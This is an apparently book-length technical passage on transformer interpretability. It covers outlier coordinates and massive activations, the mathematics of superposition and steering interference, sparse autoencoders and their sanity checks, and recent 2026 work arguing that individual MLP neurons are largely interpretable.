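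Vemula reads this as support for the functional view, but the outlier may instead have carried over from the scratch stream. The protected stream gets its content from the scratch stream through a map that starts out as a plain copy, and the outlier was in coordinate 22 of both. However, the scratch stream's concentration was lower, at 2.63. Vemula also trained a model that normalises queries and keys. Its concentration was only 0.13, and its perplexity was about the same as that of the others. Each design had only one training run, and the outliers in models this small are modest.

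The zeroing experiments show that a trained model can depend heavily on its massive activations, but this doesn't mean that every transformer needs them. The 7-billion-parameter models, which were trained with a different arrangement, do without them with no measured increase in perplexity.

### Coordinates with heavy attention weights

Researchers can also look for important coordinates by examining the weights, without running any text. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each attention matrix reads from or writes to each coordinate. They flagged a coordinate if its weights were more than four standard deviations above the average for that matrix, and called it persistent if this happened in at least three layers.

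They report 54 persistent coordinates in Llama-2-7B and 164 in Llama-3-8B. One of the 54, coordinate 2533, also has massive activations, and the matrices that compute queries read it unusually strongly in all 32 layers. Attention writes to coordinate 1512 unusually strongly in all 32 layers but rarely reads it that strongly.

Dewage and colleagues suggest that such coordinates are privileged communication channels. Their evidence shows where the connections are heavy, but not what information passes through them. Their ablations removed thousands of weights or matrix components at once, so they didn't test any coordinate on its own. Some heavy reading weights may just compensate for small gains in the preceding normalisation. McClendon and colleagues found gains of about 0.65 to 0.84 for the eight largest coordinates in one layer of a small model, compared with a median of about 1.25.

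### Coordinate 275

A more promising case is coordinate 275 in a GPT-2-scale model with 768 coordinates. After 600 training steps, it had the largest average value of any coordinate just before the final matrix. If the whole vector pointed in the negative direction of this coordinate, the model would predict each token roughly as often as it occurs in the training text. Overall frequency is a sensible guess when the context gives no better clue, so the researcher who analysed the model interprets the coordinate as a sign of uncertainty.

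The coordinate does this together with two others. The best match to the token frequencies puts about half of the vector's magnitude into coordinate 275 and a quarter each into 360 and 573. This mix gives a loss of 7.73, compared with 7.66 for the exact frequencies and 10.8 for a uniform guess. The three coordinates favour somewhat different tokens. Coordinate 275 favours commas and mid-sentence words like "and", 360 favours capitalised words that could open a document, and 573 favours word fragments such as "gorithm".

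Coordinate 275 acquired its role by chance. The token "the" makes up 3.4% of the training text, and its random starting vector had its most extreme entry, −3.72, in this coordinate, so the coordinate's average over the text was negative. In the first training step, the final matrix learned to associate negative values there with the tokens that often follow "the", which tend to be common ones. In the second step, MLP neurons learned to write negative values into the coordinate for most inputs, because common tokens are usually a good guess. This lowered 98% of the coordinate's values, which strengthened the association again.

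The rotation argument shows that this explanation is incomplete. A random starting vector has no preferred axes, so under plain gradient descent the loop should strengthen the whole direction of the vector for "the", not just its largest entry. Something that depends on the axes, most likely the optimiser, must also be involved.

Coordinate 275 passes only part of the test for meaning set out earlier. Its weights in the final matrix favour common tokens, but the analysis didn't include changing the coordinate while the model processed text, comparing it with other coordinates changed by the same amount, or checking whether its value becomes more negative when the model's prediction is less certain. "Common tokens are likely" is therefore a safer label than "the model is uncertain", since a model can be almost certain that the next token is a common one, such as a comma.

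Studies of other models also support the safer label. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that outlier dimensions in the last layer of many language models push predictions towards frequent tokens, and that the other coordinates can outweigh them when a different token fits better. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) linked outliers in the older models BERT and RoBERTa to how often tokens occur in the training data.

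### Housekeeping and concepts

These coordinates support the model's general operation by providing a place for unneeded attention or a default prediction. A coordinate that stood for a concept such as French would vary with the content of the text, and changing it would change that property of the output. The label "first token or first full stop" predicts the massive values of coordinates 1415 and 2533 quite well, but it doesn't describe what they do, because zeroing those values damages the model's predictions in general. Coordinate 275 is a less clear case because its value varies between tokens and affects the prediction directly, but it supplies a default for the whole vocabulary rather than a subject, a tone or a fact.

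The coordinates involved are a small minority in every model:

| Coordinates | Model | Number | Share of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| With massive activations | Llama-2-7B | 2 of 4,096 | 0.05% |
| Outlier dimensions | Llama-2-7B | 10 of 4,096 | 0.2% |
| Persistent in attention weights | Llama-2-7B | 54 of 4,096 | 1.3% |
| Persistent in attention weights | Llama-3-8B | 164 of 4,096 | 4.0% |
| Predicting token frequency | GPT-2-scale model | 3 of 768 | 0.4% |

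The categories can overlap, as coordinate 2533 shows. Large attention weights alone don't show that a coordinate has a function. Even if all 164 persistent coordinates in Llama-3-8B had one, the other 96% of the coordinates in its residual stream would remain unexplained.

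## How superposition mixes features in every coordinate

Most of the residual stream's coordinates could lack a nameable meaning for two reasons. The model's features may lie at an angle to the axes, in which case a better choice of axes would give each feature its own coordinate. Or the model may have more features than coordinates, in which case no choice of axes can give every feature its own.

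### Rotation and overlap

Suppose a stream has two coordinates and two features, with French along (0.71, 0.71) and computer code along (−0.71, 0.71). Both coordinates respond to both features, but the two directions are at right angles, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts French in one coordinate and code in the other without losing information. For this reason, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, don't count the arrangement as superposition. Their definition requires that the feature directions overlap, meaning that their dot products aren't zero, and that a single decoder can recover every feature's value to within a chosen error.

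A stream with *d* coordinates has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, so any further feature has to overlap with some of the others. The smallest interesting case has three features in two coordinates, with directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the features are present with strengths *a*, *b* and *c*, the stream holds

coordinate 1 = a − 0.5b − 0.5c

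coordinate 2 = 0.87b − 0.87c

Coordinate 1 mixes all three features and coordinate 2 mixes two. A value of 0 in coordinate 1 could mean that the text has none of the features, or that *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 1. Rotating the axes doesn't help, because every coordinate still depends on at least two features. A feature doesn't affect a coordinate only when its direction is at right angles to the coordinate's axis, and no axis in the plane is at right angles to two of these three directions.

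A later neuron can still pick out a single feature by taking the dot product of the stream with that feature's direction and applying a ReLU, which sets negative results to zero.

| Strengths (a, b, c) | Stream | Dot products with A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
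| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the readout is exact because the other two dot products are negative. When two are active, each subtracts half its own strength from the other's reading. Two equally strong features are therefore each read at half strength, and a feature less than half as strong as the other disappears from the readout.

The stream still contains the missing information when two features are active. The only way to write (0.5, 0.87) as a sum of at most two of the directions, with positive strengths, is A + B, so a decoder that searched for such a sum would recover both features. But when all three features are equally strong, they cancel out and the stream is the same as for a text with none of them, so no decoder can tell the two texts apart.

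### The toy model and the role of sparsity

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such arrangements. Their network doesn't process text. Its input *x* is a list of *n* made-up features, each of which is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then tries to restore it:

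h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column *i* of the matrix W is the direction of feature *i*, so *h* adds up the directions of the features present. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of *h* with every direction, and *b* is a learned offset for each feature. Training minimises the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is a number that sets how important feature *i* is.

Without the ReLU, the network stores the *m* most important features in perpendicular directions and ignores the others. With the ReLU, which features it stores and how it arranges them depend on how sparse the features are. A network with five features and two hidden numbers stored only two features when all five were always present. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

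Sparsity matters because sparse features seldom occur together. At 90% sparsity, about 33% of inputs contain exactly one of the five features and only 8% contain two or more, so the loss depends mostly on how well the network handles one feature at a time. For features at full strength, that part of the loss is

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum is the cost of failing to return the feature that is present, and the second is the cost of false readings for absent ones.

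In a pentagon of unit vectors, each direction has a dot product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings without lowering the reading of the feature that is present. An offset of −0.31 removes the neighbours' positive readings too, but it lowers the present feature's reading from 1 to 0.69. Longer vectors can correct this when the feature is at full strength, but weaker values will still come out too low.

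Shi and colleagues calculate when superposition reduces error in an even smaller network, which stores two features in one number as h = x₁ − x₂. Each feature is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. A ReLU readout fails only when both features are present, so its expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature and ignoring the other gives an error of *p*, so superposition is better whenever *p* is below 0.5. At p = 0.1, for example, the error is 0.02 with superposition and 0.1 without it. The ReLU is necessary because a purely linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are.

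The trained toy networks switched abruptly from ignoring a feature to superposing it. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

### Later theory and tests

A stream is limited less by how many features it can store than by how many can be active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that the number of stored features can grow exponentially with the width of the stream, even if the model reads each one with a dot product. But if the readout has to work for every combination of *k* active features, the width must grow almost as fast as the square of *k*. Adding an offset and a nonlinear function to the readout makes little difference to this requirement. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, showed that a width roughly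 proportional to *k* is enough for a typical combination.

Two random directions have a dot product of about 1/√d, so *k* active features shift a reading by about k/√d if all the shifts have the same sign, and by about √k/√d if the signs are random. With 100 active features in 4,096 coordinates, the typical error is about 0.16 (the 10/64 calculated earlier), but the worst is about 1.56, which is more than the reading of a feature at full strength.

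Storing features is also easier than computing new ones from them. Shi and colleagues trace a dispute about a network with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. In 2025, Braun and colleagues reported that it did better than a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, apparently by sharing neurons between inputs. In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues found that the design had unintentionally added a mixture of the inputs to the target, and that the advantage disappeared without it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained the network without the mixture. With squared error, it ignored half the inputs. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more, it handled all 100, using 5 to 7 neurons for each input and 10 to 12 inputs for each neuron. Training can therefore produce shared computation, but whether it does depends on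 the loss, and language models use neither of these losses.

Evidence from real language models is less direct. If feature directions overlap about as much as random ones, their squared dot products average 1/d, and a toy model by Liu and colleagues (2025) predicts that the loss falls in proportion to 1/d as models get wider. In open language models, they found that the loss fell roughly as 1/d^0.91, close to the prediction. But they treat each vocabulary token as a feature and analyze the final matrix, so their results don't show what the middle layers store.

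Mixed responses alone don't prove superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) imagine a single on/off neuron that helps predict the next token in four equally common situations, each with its own correct token. If the neuron responds to only one situation, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. So training favours a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things, even though no directions overlap. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the mixing in trained models comes from superposition, and work from late 2026 disputes how mixed MLP neurons are.

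### What one push does to a million features

Superposition affects steering as well as reading. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) points out that changing one feature inevitably disturbs others when they share directions.

Suppose a stream with 4,096 coordinates stores a million features along random directions of length 1. The dot product of two of these directions is typically about 1/64 in magnitude, the same as a direction's component along a single coordinate. The two match because we can rotate the stream to make one direction a coordinate axis, and the dot product is then the other direction's component along that axis.

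Now add α times the direction of feature *i* to the stream. The reading of any feature *j* becomes

wⱼ · (h + αwᵢ) = wⱼ · h + α(wⱼ · wᵢ)

For feature *i* itself, the last dot product is 1, so the reading rises by α. For each of the others it is about 1/64 in size and as likely to be negative as positive, so the reading moves by about α/64. The squares of these unintended changes add up to

1,000,000 × α²/4,096 ≈ 244α²

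compared with α² for the intended change. Placing the directions more carefully would barely reduce this. A general lower bound in Shi and colleagues' survey implies that, for a million directions of equal length in 4,096 dimensions, the total can't average less than 243α². A model can only choose which features bear the interference.

The same arithmetic applies to a single coordinate, which also overlaps with each random feature by about 1/64. Adding α to coordinate 700 therefore moves each of the million readings by about α/64. Steering along a feature has similar small effects on the other readings, but it also moves that feature's own reading by α.

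Small changes do no harm if later neurons don't respond to them. Suppose a neuron responds to a feature only when the feature's reading is above 0.25, and all absent features start at 0. The overlaps of random directions closely follow a normal distribution, so we can calculate how many absent features a push would raise above 0.25.

| Strength α | Typical change in another feature's reading | Absent features pushed above 0.25 |
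|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.063 | about 30 |
| 8 | 0.125 | about 23,000 |
| 16 | 0.25 | about 159,000 |

A push of strength 1, the feature's own strength when fully present, has no side effects here. Doubling the strength from 4 to 8 multiplies the number of false detections by about 700. This could explain why a weak push can be selective while a strong one along the same vector changes many things. The threshold is less effective in practice, because features already in the text also cause interference and bring some readings closer to 0.25.

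Thresholds can also fail when an attacker slightly activates many features, chosen because they all shift the target's reading in the same direction. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues describe a later experiment with small classifiers, in which attacks succeeded when the classes had to share dimensions but failed in all 1,000 attempts when there was a dimension for each class.

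### Real features are not random

The million directions were random, but in real models related features overlap more than they would by chance. To study why, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a network like the toy model's to store which of 10,000 common words occur in Wikipedia passages. Unlike made-up features, these words are correlated. For example, a passage that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas.

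With 200 hidden numbers, the directions formed clusters of related words, such as sports terms and proper names. With 1,000, the twelve months formed a circle, and words like "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months in which they are most common. Interference can be useful here. "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", which is usually right because the two words tend to occur together. The clusters were clearest when the network had few hidden numbers, or when training penalised large weights, as it usually does for language models.

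Giving correlated features similar directions helps a model store them but makes them harder to steer separately. If the directions for Christmas and December have a dot product of 0.3, a push of α towards Christmas raises the reading for December by 0.3α. This is about 19 times the α/64 change in a random feature, so a threshold that filters out the smaller change may not be high enough to filter out the change in December.

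Jones found that pushes above 1% of a typical vector's length harm multiplication in Qwen2.5-7B, which also suggests that assuming random overlap is too optimistic. If a vector contains 100 random features of strength 1, its length is about 10. A 1% push is then 0.1 and would move other features' readings by less than 0.002, which could hardly cause the damage. Larger overlaps between related features might be responsible. Alternatively, much of the vector's length may come from outlier coordinates, in which case a 1% push is large compared with an ordinary feature.

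The illustration also assumes that later layers read each feature along the direction that stores it, but Garg and colleagues show that this isn't necessary. If the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, a layer can still read "cat" perfectly along another vector at right angles to "happy". A model could protect particular pairs of features this way, but not all pairs if it has more features than coordinates.

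### How a sparse autoencoder looks for overlapping directions

If features are overlapping directions, looking at one coordinate at a time won't reveal them, and neither will rotating the axes. A sparse autoencoder instead tries to learn the directions from a large collection of activation vectors. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, it turns each vector *x* into a longer list *f* and then back into an approximation of *x*:

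f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here *b_e* and *b_d* are learned offsets. Each number in *f* shows how active one entry of the dictionary is, and the matching column of W_d is that entry's direction. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the approximation. The second penalises activity, so that only a few entries are active for any one vector, and λ sets the balance between the two.

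The three directions at 120 degrees show why the second term is necessary. Because A, B and C add up to zero, the vector (0.5, 0.87) equals A + B, but also 2A + 2B + C and 3A + 3B + 2C. All three reproduce it perfectly, but their penalties are 2λ, 5λ and 8λ, so training favours A + B, which has the fewest active features.

The encoder is one matrix, an offset and a ReLU, so it can't search for the best combination of features each time. It can therefore misjudge strengths when several overlapping features are active, as in the earlier table. Bricken and colleagues accepted this limit on purpose because a more powerful search might find features that the model itself can't recover, whereas the autoencoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers. The directions it finds can also serve as steering vectors.

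### From 512 neurons to 4,096 features

*Towards Monosemanticity* made this method popular. Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and collected the neurons' activations on eight billion tokens. They trained autoencoders of several sizes on these activations and studied one with 4,096 entries most closely. Most of their analysis excludes the 168 entries that were never active and the 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million.

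One of the 512 neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The dictionary entries were often much more specific. One was active mainly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the entry and 98% of those that activated it strongly. No single neuron was equivalent to this entry. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of other languages, and 27 neurons had weights of at least 0.1 in the entry's direction. Increasing the entry's activity also made Arabic script more likely in the output, so both observation and intervention linked the entry to Arabic script.

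To compare typical entries with typical neurons, one of the researchers scored 162 of them without knowing which were which. The scores covered weak as well as strong activations, because many mixed neurons look specific if one checks only their strongest activations. A score above 8 meant an entry or neuron was quite easy to interpret. The median was 12 for ranges of the entries' activations and 0 for neurons, so the researcher couldn't guess what the typical neuron stood for.

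In a second test, a language model used a description of each entry or neuron to predict which output tokens that entry or neuron would make more likely. The predictions were right 74% of the time for entries and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

Replacing the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's approximation kept 79% of the MLP's contribution to prediction, which leaves a sizeable gap for a one-layer model. The experiment used MLP activations, so it also doesn't directly show what the residual stream's coordinates contain.

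### Autoencoders on random networks

To check that the high interpretability scores reflected what their transformer had learned, Bricken and colleagues shuffled its weights and trained another autoencoder on the resulting activations. Many of the new features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file", and the researchers couldn't make sense of most of the others. They concluded that training had given the original model's activations a richer structure.

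Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a broader version of this check in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, trained autoencoders on both versions, and had a language model describe 100 entries from each. They then measured how well the descriptions predicted which tokens would activate the entries. The trained versions scored higher in the smallest models, but trained and random versions scored about the same in the largest.

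This is possible because a random network's activations still carry information about which token it received. An entry that responds only to "span" is easy to describe and predict, even though the network has learned nothing about the word. When Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random starting vector each time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance.

In trained models, the entries responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens throughout. The usual scores don't measure this difference, so a high score shows that an entry has a describable trigger but not that the model has learned a concept. The finding weakens the evidence from automated scores more than it weakens the case of the Arabic entry, which also had the expected effect on the output.

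Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. Versions with random directions or randomly chosen triggers scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They did as well on a test of editing specific facts, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.72. But Shi and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-2 Small in which autoencoders with fixed random directions were clearly worse at controlling which of two people the model named in a sentence.

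Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of autoencoder on synthetic data built from 3,200 known random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types reproduced about 71% of the variance in the data. Three found only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth found 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well with directions that aren't the model's own. The rare features it misses may be the ones a narrow intervention requires.

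Even a perfect dictionary of feature directions would not remove interference from the residual stream. The directions would still overlap, so steering along one would still change the readings of the others.

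## Whether single MLP neurons carry meaning

Unlike the coordinates of the residual stream, the MLP neurons that write into it have axes fixed by the architecture, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. A feature could therefore plausibly have a neuron to itself. For several years most interpretability researchers doubted that this happened often, because so many neurons responded to unrelated things. In 2026 several groups went back to neurons and found them much easier to understand than expected. How much easier depends partly on whether one studies which texts activate a neuron, what it adds to the stream, or what role it plays in a computation.

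### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The most famous mixed neuron, in the early image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019, researchers found that a car feature in the same network seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in neurons with spare capacity, so that later neurons could recover it. This circuit was the original example of superposition.

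Neurons in language models looked no easier to interpret. In a 2023 study at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote explanations of the neurons in a version of GPT-2, and only about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, published the same year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Many researchers moved to sparse autoencoders.

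Superposition was the usual explanation, although, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, it is only one possible cause of polysemanticity.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had been wrong about both. He had found the dog-neuron circuit with Chris Olah and started the OpenAI study, and he now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. When he looked again, he found that no later neuron uses the combination of dog neurons, so the network wasn't storing the car there for later use. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, he now thinks the other neuron detects the V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If so, it should also respond to V shapes on other objects.

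Cammarata blames the architecture of InceptionV1 for the confusing neurons in its later layers. He trained versions with ordinary improvements that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn, keeping the training data and network size the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in the improved one. He also varied the size over a 300-fold range and found that neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. If a shortage of neurons caused mixing, the smallest networks should instead have had the most mixed neurons.

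Not every result on image networks agrees. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an even older network, with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons captured less of what the network does and were harder for people to understand. AlexNet also lacks the later improvements, so this result doesn't contradict Cammarata's account of modern networks, but it suggests that a network can apply a nonlinear function to each neuron and still spread its information over many neurons.

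### Which texts activate a neuron

In most current language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata calls each sign a pole and judges the two separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and the team doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. Cammarata reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

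Judging poles separately gives a higher figure than judging whole neurons. A neuron that is strongly positive on texts about trains and strongly negative on texts about cheese has two clean poles, but no single topic describes it. Even if a neuron passes whenever both its poles are clean, a smaller share of neurons than of poles will pass. If 90% of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, both would be clean in 81% of neurons. Judging poles separately is still reasonable for studying what a neuron does, because a positive activation adds the neuron's output vector to the stream and a negative one subtracts it.

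Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from a process he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts with one trigger and develops related ones, which can lead to further ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it combined two unrelated things.

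This is the main point on which his account differs from superposition. If a network packs features together only because they rarely occur at the same time, many combinations would work almost equally well, so which features share a neuron would be largely arbitrary. If neurons grow by generalising, there is a reason for each combination, and a researcher can hope to find it. However, people are good at finding links after the fact, so a useful control would be to test how often the same judges find a link between topics from two randomly chosen neurons. Following a neuron through training gives better evidence, because researchers can observe the intermediate step ("diy" in this case).

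The 90% figure also depends on how weak an activation one counts. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations include other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the period. Whether these are separate topics or offshoots of the Titanic depends on how strictly one judges. For strong activations alone, he puts the share of poles without arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%, though his samples were fairly small. Some apparent second meanings were errors of the tool. For example, the Titanic neuron often activated just before the word "boat", but the tool used only the preceding text and missed the connection. He warns against treating any such score as precise.

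The low scores of 2023 and the high ones of 2026 therefore don't measure the same thing. The OpenAI study used weaker tools on a much older model. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer and scored weak activations as well as strong ones. The gap between 1.7% and 90% reflects these differences along with any real difference between the neurons.

A better check on a description is whether it predicts anything. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, which studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a short description of each, and then tested the descriptions in several ways:

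- **Detection.** A second model read a description and judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse. Tigges and colleagues replaced the neuron's strong activations with values that a model had predicted, token by token, from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that it was possible to undo.
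- **Writing new text.** Using a description, a model wrote passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection score is less impressive than it looks, because the judge can do well with a description that is much too broad. Suppose a neuron responds only to Colorado and its description is "places in the United States". The description fits every passage that activates the neuron and few random passages, so the judge would still score well. Passages about Utah would be a harder test, because they fit the description but don't activate the neuron. Simulation is more demanding than detection, because it requires predicting the right activation strength at each token, and the predicted activations have to work inside the model. The newly written texts show that the description is enough to activate the neuron, but not whether something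 unrelated activates it too.

### What a neuron adds to the stream

A neuron's role depends on both the inputs that activate it and the output vector it writes. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined output vectors in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its triggers, the neuron combines hacking tools with the Bible, but its output vector has the single effect of promoting the word "John".

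The neuron does this with negative activations. A neuron takes two readings of the stream, passes one of them, the gate, through the Swish curve, and multiplies the result by the other. The readings below are invented, but they follow the pattern that Shone and Dunlap report for this neuron, whose activations are all negative when the gate is open.

| Text | Gate reading | Other reading | Activation |
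|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the password cracker | 4 | −2 | −7.9 |
| Question about the fourth Gospel | 3 | −3 | −8.6 |
| Recipe | −5 | −2 | 0.07 |

In the first two cases, the neuron adds a large multiple of −*w*, where *w* is its output vector and −*w* promotes "John". In the third, the gate is nearly closed, so the neuron adds only a small multiple of +*w*. The curve never falls below about −0.28, which keeps the positive activations weak. Someone who interpreted *w* without checking the sign would get the direction backwards. An automated description of when this neuron is active, the kind earlier work relied on, doesn't mention John.

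*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) calls a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because its output vector is fixed, and the context determines only how much of that vector the neuron adds and with which sign. But a fixed vector can have more than one meaning. If it were the sum of a direction for "John" and another for "copper", the neuron would promote both whenever it was active.

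Shone and Dunlap checked how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once. They interpreted output vectors with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a way to read out what a model represents at its middle layers. They found two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The percentage refers to cases, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have only one meaning. It also leaves open what counts as a concept. For example, a computer program and an apostle share the name "John". A researcher who saw this neuron activate could predict that "John" was more likely to follow, but would have to look elsewhere in the stream to learn whether the text was about passwords or scripture.

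Shone and Dunlap also tested two objections to interpreting single neurons. The first is that a model may represent the same thing differently from layer to layer, so a description made at one layer would be useless at another. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. The second objection is that models spread facts over many neurons. This was largely true, since they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally stood for things related to the fact, so a researcher can still see how the model recalls it.

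### What role a neuron plays

A third approach is to ask what a neuron contributes to a particular computation. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. They identified 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer, picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups. Four groups were for the ideas of a capital, a state, Dallas, and Texas, and the other two were for saying a capital and saying "Austin".

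They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the group's label. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. The sixth group, labelled "state", had no such effect.

One neuron in layer 23 had a large effect by itself. According to its description, its negative pole responds to the word "is" in text about state capitals. Arora and colleagues varied its strength from zero to twice the normal value on 50 questions about state capitals. On most of them, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The effect of changing the neuron fits its description, which meets the stronger of the standards set out earlier.

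The evidence is less clear for the other neurons. The researchers chose the 23 for their descriptions, so we can't use them to estimate how many of the 257 are interpretable. Even some of the 23 have descriptions that don't match their group. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The neurons' labels in the circuit are based on their role in answering this question, and they might have a different role in another.

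Tigges and colleagues turned this idea into a general method for classifying neurons. Each time a neuron was strongly active, they traced which earlier neurons caused the activation and which later neurons it affected. They grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. For instance, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. A list of the texts that activate it would include both topics, but the tornado mode accounts for only a small part of its effect. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

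Whether the "John" neuron has a single meaning depends on the definition. It is polysemantic by its triggers but has one meaning by its output, because it always promotes the same word. It would still have two modes if different earlier neurons drive it in the password and Gospel contexts, which seems likely.

### How many neurons a prediction needs

Even if every neuron had a clear description, a prediction that depended on all of them would be very hard to explain. Arora and colleagues therefore tested how few neurons are enough for one grammatical task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. For example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the neurons by their contribution to this preference and another 40 pairs to test the result.

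To test a set of neurons, they fixed all the others at their average activations and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained:

faithfulness = (*m*_set − *m*_none) / (*m*_full − *m*_none)

Here *m* is the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. It is measured for the chosen set, for a model with every neuron at its average, and for the full model. If the three values were 3.6, 0 and 4, faithfulness would be 0.9. They also did the reverse, fixing the chosen neurons at their averages to see whether the preference disappeared.

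About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Sparse autoencoder features did no better with sets of the same size. This comparison depends on how the neurons are ranked. With integrated gradients, an older ranking method, it took somewhat more neurons than autoencoder features to get the same results. RelP, a newer method that replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations when it assigns credit, eliminated that difference.

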